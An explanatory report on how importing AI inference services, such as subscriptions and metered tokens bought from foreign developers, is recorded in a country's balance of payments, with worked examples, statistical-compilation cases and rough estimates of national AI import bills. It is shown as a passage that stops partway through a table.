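# Balance of payments effects of importing AI inference services

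## Buying AI from abroad and the balance of payments

When a firm pays a foreign company to use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its country imports a service. The payment enters the country's balance of payments, which records all transactions between its residents and the rest of the world in a period. Most countries are non-frontier economies, meaning that no company in them develops leading AI models, so their firms, households and public bodies buy or adapt models from elsewhere, chiefly the United States.

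An engineering firm in Chile might want ChatGPT, the assistant sold by the American company OpenAI, for all 40 of its employees. At the prices in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*, a standard seat costs $20 per user a month in most countries if the customer pays by the year, so 40 seats cost $9,600 a year. The firm also wants a program that reads tender documents and drafts replies. The subscription does not cover this, because OpenAI bills separately, by quantity, when a customer's own software calls its models. If the program sends the model 50 million units of text each month and receives 10 million back, the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* put the monthly cost at $200 with GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 per million units in, $10 per million out) or $800 with the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 and $40). With Sol, the firm pays $12,000 a year in all. Similar payments from across the economy make up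 Chile's AI import bill, the total that a country's residents pay to non-residents for AI services in a period.

### Inference, tokens and the companies that sell them

Text is billed in tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, but the ratio differs between languages, so the Chilean firm cannot use the English ratio to work out the cost of its Spanish documents. It also cannot judge the bill by the length of the replies, because many models first produce reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output even though the user does not see them in the answer.

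Running a trained model to answer a request is inference. Training is the earlier and separate computation that produces the model. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a running cost that grows with use, and likens tokens to electricity: buyers pay by the metered unit and cannot store it. Xing writes the cost of a token as

cost per token = (training cost ÷ tokens served over the model's lifetime) + cost of running the model for one more token.

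The importing country's payments for AI inference recur for as long as its firms use the model and rise as they use it more, unlike the one-time payment for an imported machine. Any price that covers full cost also includes a share of the cost of training the model, which took place abroad before the customer signed up.

Up to three kinds of company can stand between the model and the user. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. A cloud provider rents out the computers on which it runs and often sells access to the model as well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as places to buy that model, besides Anthropic itself. A reseller buys access from either of them and sells it on, often inside its own product. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI gives Microsoft 20 per cent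 of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. These transfers between American companies do not affect Chile's accounts. If the engineering firm buys from a reseller in Santiago, however, it pays a Chilean company, and only the sum that the reseller passes on to its foreign supplier leaves the country.

Few companies supply frontier models. In 2026 The Information put the combined annual revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups at close to $80 billion, of which Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 per cent, The Decoder reports. Their share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. The count covers only start-ups, and adding Google and Microsoft would lower the two leaders' share but hardly reduce the dominance of American suppliers. Computing power is as concentrated.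 *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the capacity for developing and running frontier systems, and calls all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

Sellers still face competition on price, even though the market is concentrated. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names these cheaper models as a source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80 per cent and that of the mid-range version by 20 per cent. It did not change the price of the most powerful version, which suggests that the pressure is weakest on the most advanced models. The Chilean firm could also run an open-weight model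 on a machine in Santiago, in which case its imports would consist mostly of hardware.

### Residents and non-residents

Whether a payment belongs in the balance of payments depends on where the payer and recipient are resident. Under the international standard described in the UN Statistics Division's *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, each household, company or public body is resident in the territory where it has its "centre of predominant economic interest". In practice, this means a place from which it has carried on, or intends to carry on, economic activity for a year or more. Nationality and ownership do not determine residence, so a subsidiary is resident in the country where it operates, even if its parent is elsewhere. A foreign company's branch also counts as a separate resident unit once it has produced in a country for about a year.

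If OpenAI in the United States sells the subscription, Chile imports a service. If OpenAI instead sold it through a Chilean subsidiary, the $9,600 would pass between two Chilean residents and would not appear in the balance of payments, but the subsidiary's own payments to its parent would.

The computers may be in a different country from the supplier. OpenAI charges 10 per cent more to process requests to its recent models in a region the customer chooses. If it served the engineering firm from machines rented in a Chilean company's data centre, the firm would still be importing from OpenAI, and Chile would be exporting a hosting service to OpenAI. Foreign-hosted AI therefore means AI that a company resident abroad supplies from computers abroad.

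### The accounts and why they balance

Statisticians around the world follow a manual from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). One of its chapters, *Overview of the Integrated Framework*, divides the balance of payments into three accounts: current, capital and financial. The current account covers goods, services, income and transfers. The manual's seventh edition, BPM7, released in March 2025, renames primary and secondary income "earned income" and "transfer income" (IMF, 2025). The target date for countries to adopt BPM7 and its companion, the System of National Accounts (SNA), is 2029–30 (Sanchez-Munez, 2026, *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*), so the older names will be around for some time.

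The IMF illustrates the accounts with an invented economy. That economy's current account figures appear below, next to the kind of AI-related transaction that would fall under each part.

| Part of the current account | Received from abroad | Paid abroad | Balance | AI-related example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 462 | 392 | 70 | Imported chips and servers for a local data centre |
| Services | 78 | 107 | −29 | Subscriptions and tokens from a foreign developer |
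| Primary income | 50 | 40 | 10 | Profits that a local subsidiary earns for its foreign parent |
| Secondary income (transfers) | 17 | 55 | −38 | Income tax that a government collects from a foreign supplier |
| Current account | 607 | 594 | 13 | |

This economy buys far more services than it sells and still runs a current account surplus, because its goods exports more than make up the difference. Its deficit in AI services can likewise grow while the current account stays in surplus.

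The financial account records transactions that change a country's claims on foreigners and its debts to them. In the IMF's example economy, residents acquired 57 of foreign assets and took on 47 of new liabilities, a balance of 10. The current account surplus of 13, less a deficit of 3 on the capital account (which covers items such as debt forgiveness and sales of land to embassies), is also 10.

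The two sides match because the accounts use double entry, which records every transaction as a credit and an equal debit. Exports, income receivable, a fall in foreign assets and a rise in foreign liabilities are credits, and their opposites are debits. The Chilean firm's $12,000 purchase is a debit under imports of services. The matching credit depends on whether and how the firm has paid. If its bank draws on a dollar deposit in New York, Chile's foreign assets fall by $12,000. If the bill is still unpaid at the end of the quarter, Chile's foreign liabilities rise by $12,000. Either way, the current account and financial account balances both fall by $12,000.

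The balance of payments balances for every country, so balancing does not show that an economy is healthy. A country with a deficit on its current and capital accounts covers it by reducing its foreign assets or increasing its foreign liabilities. In published figures the two sides rarely match exactly, and statisticians report the gap as a statistical discrepancy. If they recorded the fall in the New York deposit but missed the purchase of AI, the discrepancy would be −$12,000.

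### Saving, investment and the current account

A second relationship links the current account to decisions inside the country. The derivation in the IMF's *Selected Issues in Integrated Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Analysis* starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. GDP equals household consumption (C), government consumption (G) and investment (I), plus exports (X), minus imports (M):

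GDP = C + G + I + X − M

Adding net income and transfers from abroad (N) gives the nation's disposable income. Saving (S) is the part of that income that households and government do not consume:

S = GDP + N − C − G = I + X − M + N

The last three terms, X − M + N, are the current account. Therefore

current account = S − I.

Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000. Its households and government consume 780, and it invests 240. It exports 300, imports 320, and pays 10 more abroad in interest and profits than it receives. Its current account is therefore 300 − 320 − 10 = −30. The current account also equals saving minus investment. The country's disposable income is 1,000 − 10 = 990, so its saving is 990 − 780 = 210, and saving minus investment is 210 − 240 = −30. The country spends 30 more than its income, and the rest of the world finances the difference.

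Suppose its firms now import 5 more of AI services. If the deficit grows to 35, the gap between investment and saving must also have grown by 5. If the firms instead cut software imports by 5 to pay for the AI, the deficit stays at 30 and neither saving nor investment needs to change. The equation holds in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict which will occur, which is why the IMF warns against reading causes into it.

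### Three effects that need not move together

A government with a growing AI import bill has reason to ask how the imports affect its current account, domestic value capture and tax revenue. The current account question is whether the country's deficit widens, or its surplus shrinks, once everything else has adjusted. Domestic value capture is the share of spending on AI that becomes income of the buying country's residents or government. The effect on tax revenue depends on who earns the money, where they are legally taxable, and what the AI replaced.

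The engineering firm's $12,000 can affect each quite differently. The cases below include only the first round of payments and assume that the drafting office buys nothing from abroad.

| What the firm does | Current account | Payment that stays in Chile | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys from a developer abroad, on top of its other purchases | −$12,000 | $0 | No profits tax from the developer |
| Buys from a developer abroad and cancels $12,000 of foreign software | No change | $0 | No change |
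| Buys from a developer abroad and drops a $12,000 contract with a Chilean drafting office | −$12,000 | $0 | Chile loses tax on the office's wages and profits |
| Buys from a Chilean reseller that pays $10,000 to a developer abroad | −$10,000 | $2,000 | Chile can tax the reseller's wages and profits |

If a Chilean buyer replaces foreign software with foreign AI at the same price, the current account doesn't change, but Chilean residents earn nothing from the AI. Trade statistics don't show whether an imported AI service replaced work by a Chilean office, in which case the office loses a client and the treasury loses the taxes on that work. A country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a taxable presence such as a fixed place of business. It can, however, charge value-added tax on a household's foreign subscription,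 and so collect revenue from a sale on which no local supplier earned anything.

The effect also depends on what the buyer does with the AI, which these cases leave out. If the tender program helps the engineering firm win a $50,000 contract in Peru, Chile's exports rise by more than four times what it paid for the AI, and Chile can tax the firm's profit on the job. If the firm pays $9,600 for 40 seats that its staff hardly use, the money leaves Chile with little in return.

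## How a payment for foreign AI is recorded, and when it is missed

The $12,000 that the Chilean engineering firm pays for AI appears in Chile's balance of payments only if the accounts have a category for it and Chile's statisticians learn of the payment. The IMF's *Services Account*, the draft services chapter of BPM7, lists AI systems such as chatbots and virtual assistants under computer services, together with software downloads, web hosting and cloud computing. The previous edition, BPM6, which countries use until they adopt BPM7, also has a category for computer services but does not name cloud computing.

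The new manual defines cloud computing as computing, data storage, software and related services that users access over a network and suppliers meter and provide on demand. During the consultation, a respondent pointed out that the draft did not explain AI services. The editors proposed adding "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence on what the cloud helps to deliver, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

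BPM7 puts chatbots that summarise information or translate, in answer to questions on a wide range of topics, on a different line, information services, with search engines and news agencies. The engineering firm's tender program digests documents and also drafts replies, so two compilers could reasonably put the same bill on different lines. This would not affect the total one level up, because BPM7 takes telecommunications out of the old combined category but keeps computer and information services under one heading, as the IMF's *Changes from BPM6* sets out.

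The manual classifies a service by its nature, not by how it reaches the customer. If an accountant in Lima uses a chatbot to prepare a Chilean firm's books and emails them to Santiago, Chile records an import of accounting services. If the firm buys a foreign drone with built-in image recognition, Chile records an import of a good. AI that is used to produce another service or built into a good is therefore not recorded under computer services.

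The date of the entry can also differ from the date of the payment, because compilers record a service when the supplier delivers it. Suppose the firm pays the $9,600 for its 40 seats in January. Chile's service imports rise by $2,400 each quarter. The first-quarter financial account shows a $9,600 fall in the firm's foreign deposit and a $7,200 rise in trade advances. These advances are a claim on OpenAI that falls to zero by December. Prepaid tokens follow the same rule, so unused credit is an asset and not yet an import.

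### The cases in numbers

The most detailed instructions for such payments are in the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a 2026 draft for worldwide consultation. IMF staff wrote it with contributions from Eurostat (the European Union's statistical office), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bank of Japan. It distinguishes three main layers of cloud service. Infrastructure services rent out servers and storage, platform services add tools for building programs, and software services deliver a finished application. By these definitions, a ChatGPT seat is a software service, the tender program's calls to a model are closest to a platform service, and a rented server that runs an open-weight model is an infrastructure service.

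In Case 1, users in country A pay 100 to a cloud company in country B. Country A records 100 in computer services imports, and country B records 100 in exports. The engineering firm's purchase from OpenAI in the United States is an example of this case.

In Case 2, the users pay 100 to the company's subsidiary in A, which keeps their data in data centres there. Because the users and the subsidiary are both residents of A, the 100 is not recorded in the balance of payments. The subsidiary then pays its parent in B a dividend of 40, which A records under primary income. The services account does not show that A's users depend on a foreign supplier.

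The same 40 can appear on other lines of A's accounts. If the subsidiary earns 40 and pays out only 10, BPM7 counts the other 30 as reinvested earnings, which A records both as income due to the parent and as a new investment by the parent. A local subsidiary of an AI developer might also pay its parent a licence fee of 30 for the right to distribute the model. Its profit then falls to 10, and A records 30 under charges for the use of intellectual property and 10 under primary income. A's current account is −40 in both cases. An analyst measuring what such a country pays for foreign AI therefore has to look at income and licence fees as well as computer services.

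Case 3 involves three countries. Users in A pay 100 to the company's headquarters in C, but a subsidiary in B does the computing. Headquarters sends the subsidiary 60 to cover its data centre's running costs. The drafters set out an ideal and a practical way to record this.

| Country | Ideal recording | Practical recording | Current account under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (users) | Imports services of 100 from B | Imports services of 100 from C | −100 |
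| B (data centre) | Exports services of 100 to A and pays a dividend of 40 to C | Exports services of 60 to C | +60 |
| C (headquarters) | Receives a dividend of 40 from B | Exports services of 100 to A and imports services of 60 from B | +40 |

The two methods differ over the 40 that headquarters keeps. The ideal method treats B as the producer of the whole service, so the 40 is profit that the subsidiary in B passed to its parent without declaring a dividend. Compilers have to impute two payments that nobody made, 100 from A to B and 40 from B to C. The practical method records the payments actually made, so the 40 counts toward C's net exports of services. Since net exports of services are part of GDP and dividends are not, the practical method records 40 of GDP in C instead of B. It also raises the three countries' combined service exports from 100 to 160.

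The choice of method matters more to an importing country when the data centre is on its own territory. Suppose users in A pay 100 to headquarters in C, which sends 60 to a subsidiary in A that does the computing. Under the practical method, A has service imports of 100 and exports of 60, while under the ideal method it has no trade in services and pays a dividend of 40. A's current account is −40 either way, but an estimate of its AI import bill based on service imports would be 100 under the practical method and zero under the ideal one.

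### Why the drafters chose the practical method

The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommends the practical method mainly because compilers lack the information the ideal method requires. Workloads move between data centres, and even suppliers cannot easily determine where a given job ran. Imputation also works only if every country involved does it. If A's compilers recorded an import of 100 from B while B's compilers recorded only the 60 that arrived from C, their figures would conflict. The group would therefore reserve the ideal method for cases where compilers have reliable evidence of the service's origin.

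They also consider an argument of principle for treating C as the supplier, which is that headquarters usually bears the risks and takes the rewards of the contract. They find it appealing but at odds with the residence principle. The argument is stronger for AI than for plain storage. Part of what the user pays for is the model, which the data centre staff in B did not develop, so assigning the whole 100 to B would credit B with work done elsewhere.

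For software and platform services, the drafters attribute the import to the country of the contracting party, wherever the servers are. In Case 4, a user in A signs a contract with a software company in B and chooses to keep the data in a data centre in A. Compilers should still record an import from B, because users seldom know what agreements their supplier has with the owners of the servers. This rule would cover most purchases of AI, since firms mostly buy finished assistants or access through a developer's platform. The Chilean firm's $12,000 would therefore count as an import from the United States wherever OpenAI ran the model. The drafters say they may revisit the rule as the business changes.

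### Invoices from Luxembourg and Ireland

The practical method can lead compilers to record the wrong partner country when a fourth country sends the invoice. In Case 3A, users in A pay 100 to a billing centre in D, which passes the 100 on to headquarters in C, and headquarters again sends 60 to the data centre in B. If compilers follow these payments, D, C and B record service exports of 100, 100 and 60, a total of 260 for a service that cost users 100. D's current account is unchanged because it receives and pays the same amount, but A's statistics show D as the source of the whole import.

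Luxembourg is one such country. Companies invoice for cloud services from several billing centres there, although they have neither their headquarters nor their cloud-related intellectual property in the country. Tax planning adds a second distortion, because multinational groups move intellectual property to low-tax countries and set the prices of internal transactions so that profit arises there. In 2016, Ireland and the Netherlands accounted for 2 per cent of the GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but 53 per cent of its exports of computer services, according to an IMF working paper by Baer, Lee and Tebrake.

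A rise in Chile's recorded imports of computer services from Ireland could mean more business for Irish companies or more invoices from the Irish subsidiaries of American ones. Data by partner country are therefore a poor guide to how much a country depends on American AI. Chile's total is more reliable, because payments to Dublin and San Francisco both count as imports. Totals are less reliable inside the European Union, where a customer may be invoiced from another member state for a service supplied by a data centre in the customer's own country. Member states then record cross-border trade in a service that never crossed a border, and Eurostat cannot say how much of this trade there is.

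### How statisticians find out

Statisticians learn of payments for cloud services mainly by surveying companies. Some central banks also collect reports on payments abroad, but these usually show who sent the bill rather than who did the computing. In September 2025 Eurostat asked the EU's member states what they could measure. About half of the reporting countries answered, and they described serious difficulty collecting data on most cross-border cloud activity. Those with some information relied on direct surveys and made little use of tax records, business registers or payment data. They also struggled to tell one type of cloud service from another and short contracts from long ones. Most expected their methods to improve. The countries that did not reply may be no better placed, in which case the answers overstate how well the EU can measure this activity.

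American export figures could in principle fill the gap, because most of the payments end up with American companies. However, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts reports that when BEA added questions on cloud computing to its 2019 and 2024 surveys of American companies' investments abroad, few companies answered them. Some that did answer misunderstood the question. They did not supply cloud services, and reported revenue that they attributed to moving their own computer systems to the cloud.

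BEA's separate surveys of trade in services combine cloud computing with data storage. This combined category grew from 4 per cent of American exports of computer services in 2006 to 22 per cent in 2024, and from 1 per cent to 22 per cent of imports. These figures include some AI services, but BEA does not list them separately, and a company that sells chatbot subscriptions might well report those sales as software instead.

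The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of BPM7, suggests that if a country produces no cloud services, its businesses' total spending on them could serve as a reliable estimate of imports, because everything they use must come from abroad. The same method could work for AI in a non-frontier economy after two subtractions. One is the margin of local resellers, which stays at home. The other is spending on local companies that host open-weight models, because these companies are producers even if they did not develop the models. The estimate would still leave out households.

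### Six hard cases

A student in Valparaíso who uses a foreign chatbot for free creates no entry, because compilers value what a commercial company supplies at its price, which here is zero. The student's personal data do not count as payment in kind, because IMF rules do not treat consent to data collection as production. The cost of the free service enters the accounts through the products the service helps sell. If the Chilean engineering firm buys seats from the same company, part of its $9,600 pays for free users around the world, and that part is included in Chile's imports.

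If advertising pays for the chatbot, the entry depends on who advertises. A Chilean bank that buys space in a foreign chatbot imports advertising, which BPM7 puts under professional and management consulting services. If an American airline buys space in an American-owned chatbot to reach Chileans, the payment stays within the United States and Chile records nothing, even if Chileans use the chatbot just as much as in the first case.

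Payments for foreign office software with built-in AI are recorded, but the AI part is not shown separately. Suppose a foreign supplier adds an assistant to its word-processing and email package and raises the price from $30 to $36 a seat. Chile's imports of computer services rise by $6 a seat, but the increase is not identified as spending on AI. If the supplier adds the assistant without raising the price, imports stay the same, or could fall if the engineering firm decides the assistant is good enough and cancels its ChatGPT seats.

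A household that pays a foreign developer $20 a month by card imports a service, just as a company would. The rule is clear, but the payment is hard to observe because enterprise surveys do not reach households and often miss small firms. The cloud guidance suggests supplementing them with web traffic, app usage and transaction data from platforms, and economists have also used card records to estimate the amounts. If the household subscribes through an app store that acts only as an intermediary, compilers should still record an import of the full $20 from the developer. The developer pays the store's commission, which affects Chile's accounts only if the store is a Chilean resident.

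Open-weight models divide the transaction in two. A Chilean firm that downloads one free of charge imports nothing by doing so. If it then rents computing power by the hour from a foreign cloud company to run the model, it imports a computer service, and the question of ideal and practical recording returns, because this is an infrastructure service. Other contracts for the same machines lead to other entries:

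| Arrangement for running the model abroad | Entry in Chile's accounts |
|---|---|
| The firm rents computing power on demand | Import of computer services |
| It rents a computer without anyone to operate it | Import of operating leasing services |
| It has a dedicated server on a long contract and bears the operating risk | Financial lease: the firm counts as the server's owner and owes a loan |
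| It places its own server in a foreign data centre | Import of hosting, a computer service |

If the firm runs the model on its own servers in Santiago, it imports no services. If the servers came from abroad, Chile recorded them once as imported goods, and generating tokens on them adds nothing further. If the model's owner charges for it, a licence to use the model is an import of computer services, while a licence to reproduce or distribute it falls under charges for the use of intellectual property. If the firm instead rents servers in Santiago from a foreign company's subsidiary, Case 2 applies, and the profits that go abroad are recorded under primary income.

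### A line for AI

The Extended Balance of Payments Services classification, whose new version is EBOPS 2026, breaks down services in more detail than BPM7 does. EBOPS 2026 is part of a manual on trade in services that the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in early 2026, as ATTA's *UN Tourism Advances Global Standards for Tourism Measurement* (2026) reports. The WTO's *Services Trade Statistics Academy* scheduled a week of training in October 2026 for compilers in developing economies.

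The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts singles out one change in EBOPS 2026, which will let compilers separate purchases of intellectual property products that count as investment from those that count as current spending. National accountants treat software licences of a year or more as investment, and for practical reasons they include one-year licences that renew automatically. If the engineering firm's seats come with such a licence, the $9,600 it spends on them could count as investment, while the $2,400 it spends on tokens is current spending. Both are imports of services, and separating them by use does not show that either is AI.

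The IMF draft, which serves both BPM7 and the SNA, goes further for AI as an asset, encouraging countries to report AI systems separately within their investment in software. That figure would include a model a Chilean bank develops for itself or licenses for several years, but not tokens it buys as needed, so it would miss much of what a non-frontier economy imports.

The sample questionnaire in the cloud guidance covers the type of cloud service a company uses, its yearly spending on foreign suppliers, the location of their data centres and whether that location differs from the billing address. It has no question on AI, so a statistical office that starts from this form will have to add one to measure its country's AI import bill.

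## How large AI import bills are

World exports of services came to about $9.6 trillion in 2025, and about $5.3 trillion of that was delivered over computer networks, according to calculations by 五味 (2026) in *生成AIが迫るアジア新興国のデジタルサービス輸出の構造転換*, written for Japan's Institute for International Monetary Affairs. Since one country's export is another's import, $5.3 trillion is an upper limit on what all countries together paid for AI services from abroad that year. They paid far less than that, because AI belongs mostly to computer services, and the $5.3 trillion also includes finance, telecommunications, entertainment and professional work such as consulting.

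Official trade data cannot narrow down the size of AI import bills because they don't report AI separately. The World Bank's *Communications, computer, etc. (% of service imports, BoP)*, for example, gives each country a single figure for the whole category. Estimates therefore have to start from sellers' accounts or buyers' payment records.

### What AI companies earn abroad

The best evidence from the sellers' side comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, which the company must file before it lists shares in the United States. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) that about a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside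 the United States. Foreign customers therefore paid Anthropic roughly $1.5 billion that year.

OpenAI was larger in 2025, with audited revenue of $13.07 billion according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors, which does not split the figure by region. If OpenAI also earned a third of its revenue abroad, the two companies together took $5.9 billion from foreign customers, or 0.11 per cent of the world's digitally delivered services. Even if all their revenue had come from abroad, the share would have been only 0.33 per cent. Google, Microsoft and smaller developers would add to this, but AI was still a very small item in world trade in 2025.

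Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025, and $17.0 billion of it came in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile. A full year at the third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion. If a third still came from abroad, foreign customers would pay Anthropic about $22.6 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of the 2025 total for digitally delivered services.

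The one-third share is only a rough guide to what other countries import. Many buyers get Anthropic's models from a cloud company. 东方财富网's *Anthropic收入结构曝光* (2026) reports that sales through Amazon and Google brought in $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and that Anthropic paid the cloud companies about $351 million for them. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts these sales gross, including the cloud company's cut. Gross is the right measure for an import bill because the buyer pays the full price, but adding Amazon's AI sales to Anthropic's would count the same purchases twice.

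A third is probably too low an estimate of the share of Anthropic's output that foreigners end up paying for, because software companies build its models into products that they sell abroad. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). When an American software company buys tokens and sells the finished product to an engineering firm in Chile, Anthropic's sale is American, but Chile has imported software that contains AI.

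### Why counts of users mislead

In September 2025 nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, took place outside the United States, according to Malay Mail (2025). The share of Anthropic's revenue from abroad was less than half as high, partly because many consumers use Claude free of charge. Consumers also bring in little of Anthropic's revenue. Subscriptions, including those that businesses buy, made up 21 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the rest came from charges for metered use.

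The revenue is also concentrated in large accounts. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of the total, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $230 a year, which is close to the price of a $20 monthly subscription. A country with many chatbot users but few large corporate buyers could therefore have a small AI import bill.

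The country figures that AI companies publish measure use, not payment. Anthropic publishes Claude use per 100,000 people of working age, Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI tools, and OpenAI gives only a ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares these three sets of figures with an index of how much working time AI could save, given each country's mix of jobs. The index runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A country that scores 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per person, and the share of its people who use AI is 19 percentage points higher.

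Because the index depends largely on office work, AI import bills are probably more concentrated in countries with many office workers than AI users are. But the Claude data cover only the chat product and leave out the tokens that companies buy for their own software, which account for the large bills.

### What Namibian bank cards show

Payment records come closer to the import bill. Kagola, Mbazuvara and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Insights*, used card data held by the Bank of Namibia, the country's central bank, to estimate how much Namibians spend on digital services from abroad. Since July 2019, commercial banks have reported every international card payment to the central bank, however small. The researchers sorted payments made with Namibian cards to foreign merchants from 2020 to 2024 by the four-digit code for each merchant's main line of business. They discarded 191 codes,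 such as those for cash withdrawals, and kept 347.

Next they sorted the merchants' names into thirteen kinds of service, including AI subscriptions. They sorted a sample by hand and used a program that matches variant spellings for the rest. They also removed payments that only looked foreign. For example, if a Namibian books a Namibian guesthouse through Airbnb, the card record may show a payment to Ireland, but only Airbnb's fee is an import.

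According to the study's abstract, digital purchases from abroad rose from $27 million in 2020 to $111.2 million in 2024. The study's table starts from $34.4 million, which fits the $76.7 million increase given in the text, so the total probably tripled rather than quadrupled. Most of the 2024 total, $69.0 million, went on services that people ordered online but used in person, such as flights and hotels. Services delivered over the network came to $42.1 million.

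AI subscriptions accounted for $0.2 million in 2024, compared with $9.8 million for software and cloud storage and $6.6 million for video streaming. At $20 a month, $0.2 million pays for about 830 year-long subscriptions, in a country with 1.7 million internet users.

That figure is a lower bound for several reasons. The study leaves out mobile payments and wire transfers, which larger companies are likely to use for big invoices. It also relies on merchant names to identify purchases, but Apple and Microsoft each sell many things under one name. The study used prices to tell these apart, treating Microsoft charges of $9.99 and $6.99 as office software and cloud services. An AI assistant bought through Apple's app store could easily have been counted under applications, a category worth $8.0 million. Some errors inflate the total instead. For example, a foreign student who pays with a Namibian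 card counts as a Namibian importer.

Namibia's official statistics had missed these payments altogether because the central bank compiled its services data from wire transfers. The bank expected to add the card data by 2026. For AI, the age of the records matters more than any gap in coverage, because they stop in 2024 and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in all of 2024.

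### When cheaper AI makes the bill larger

An AI import bill is price times quantity, and the two have been moving in opposite directions. Suppose the Chilean engineering firm spends $200 a month on tokens for its tender program and the price halves. If the firm buys the same number of tokens, its bill falls to $100. If it buys 50% more, the bill is $150, and if it buys twice as many, the bill is $200 again. If it finds enough new uses to buy three times as many, the bill rises to $300.

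Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1 per cent change in price. They usually leave out the minus sign. When elasticity is below one, a price fall shrinks the bill, and when it is above one, a price fall enlarges it. For large price changes, if the elasticity e stays constant,

new bill ÷ old bill = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e).

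Price falls in AI are very large. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The effect of a 13-fold fall depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Import bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | Falls by 72 per cent |
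| 1 | 13 times as much | No change |
| 1.2 | 22 times as much | Rises by 67 per cent |
| 2 | 169 times as much | 13 times as large |

Anthropic's revenue also grew 13-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The elasticity of 2 implied by these two figures is misleading. Elasticity measures how buyers respond to price when nothing else changes, but that year the models became able to do new kinds of work. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come at the expense of its rivals. Few customers received the full price cut, because Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance and many buyers move to better models as these appear. Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the more capable Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

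Anthropic estimates that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Much of the growth over the year came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Falling prices have therefore not reduced what the world pays for AI, and a government that expects them to shrink its country's import bill is likely to be disappointed. Individual buyers can still save money. A publisher that translates the same 500 manuals every year gains from every price cut. But a bank that used to check one transaction in a hundred and now uses AI to check them all will probably pay more.

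### An estimate for a middle-income country

Take an invented country with 50 million people, 20 million of them in work, a GDP of $500 billion and imports of goods and services worth $125 billion. Its AI import bill has two parts, subscriptions and business use by the token. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with a paid subscription | 0.5 per cent of the population | Guess, well above Namibia's rate in 2024 |
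| Price of a subscription | $20 a month | List price of a basic plan |
| Office workers | 30 per cent of those in work | Between India (14 per cent) and the United States (61 per cent) |
| Office workers whose employer buys tokens for their work | 10 per cent | Guess |
| Tokens for each such worker | 5 million in and 1 million out a month | Guess, with the same ratio as the Chilean firm |
| Price of tokens | $2 per million in, $10 per million out | List price of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol |
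| Share of the spending that goes abroad | All of it | Simplification |

Subscriptions cost 250,000 people $240 a year each, or $60 million in total. Businesses use AI for 600,000 workers, each using $10 of input and $10 of output a month. That is $240 a year per worker, or $144 million in total. The country's AI import bill is then $204 million, equal to 0.04 per cent of GDP and 0.16 per cent of all imports. This is as much as 17,000 firms like the Chilean one would spend, each paying $12,000 a year.

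The sellers' revenue gives a rough check on the first estimate. At the third-quarter rate, foreign customers would pay Anthropic $22.6 billion a year, which is 0.06 per cent of the world's exports of goods and services in 2025. A country with $125 billion of imports that spent the same share of them on Anthropic's services would pay $79 million. Doubling this to allow for OpenAI and other suppliers gives $158 million, which is near the first estimate. A middle-income country may well buy less than the average, since AI use is higher in countries with more office work.

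Some of the assumptions could be very wrong, so the next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Low value | Bill | High value | Bill |
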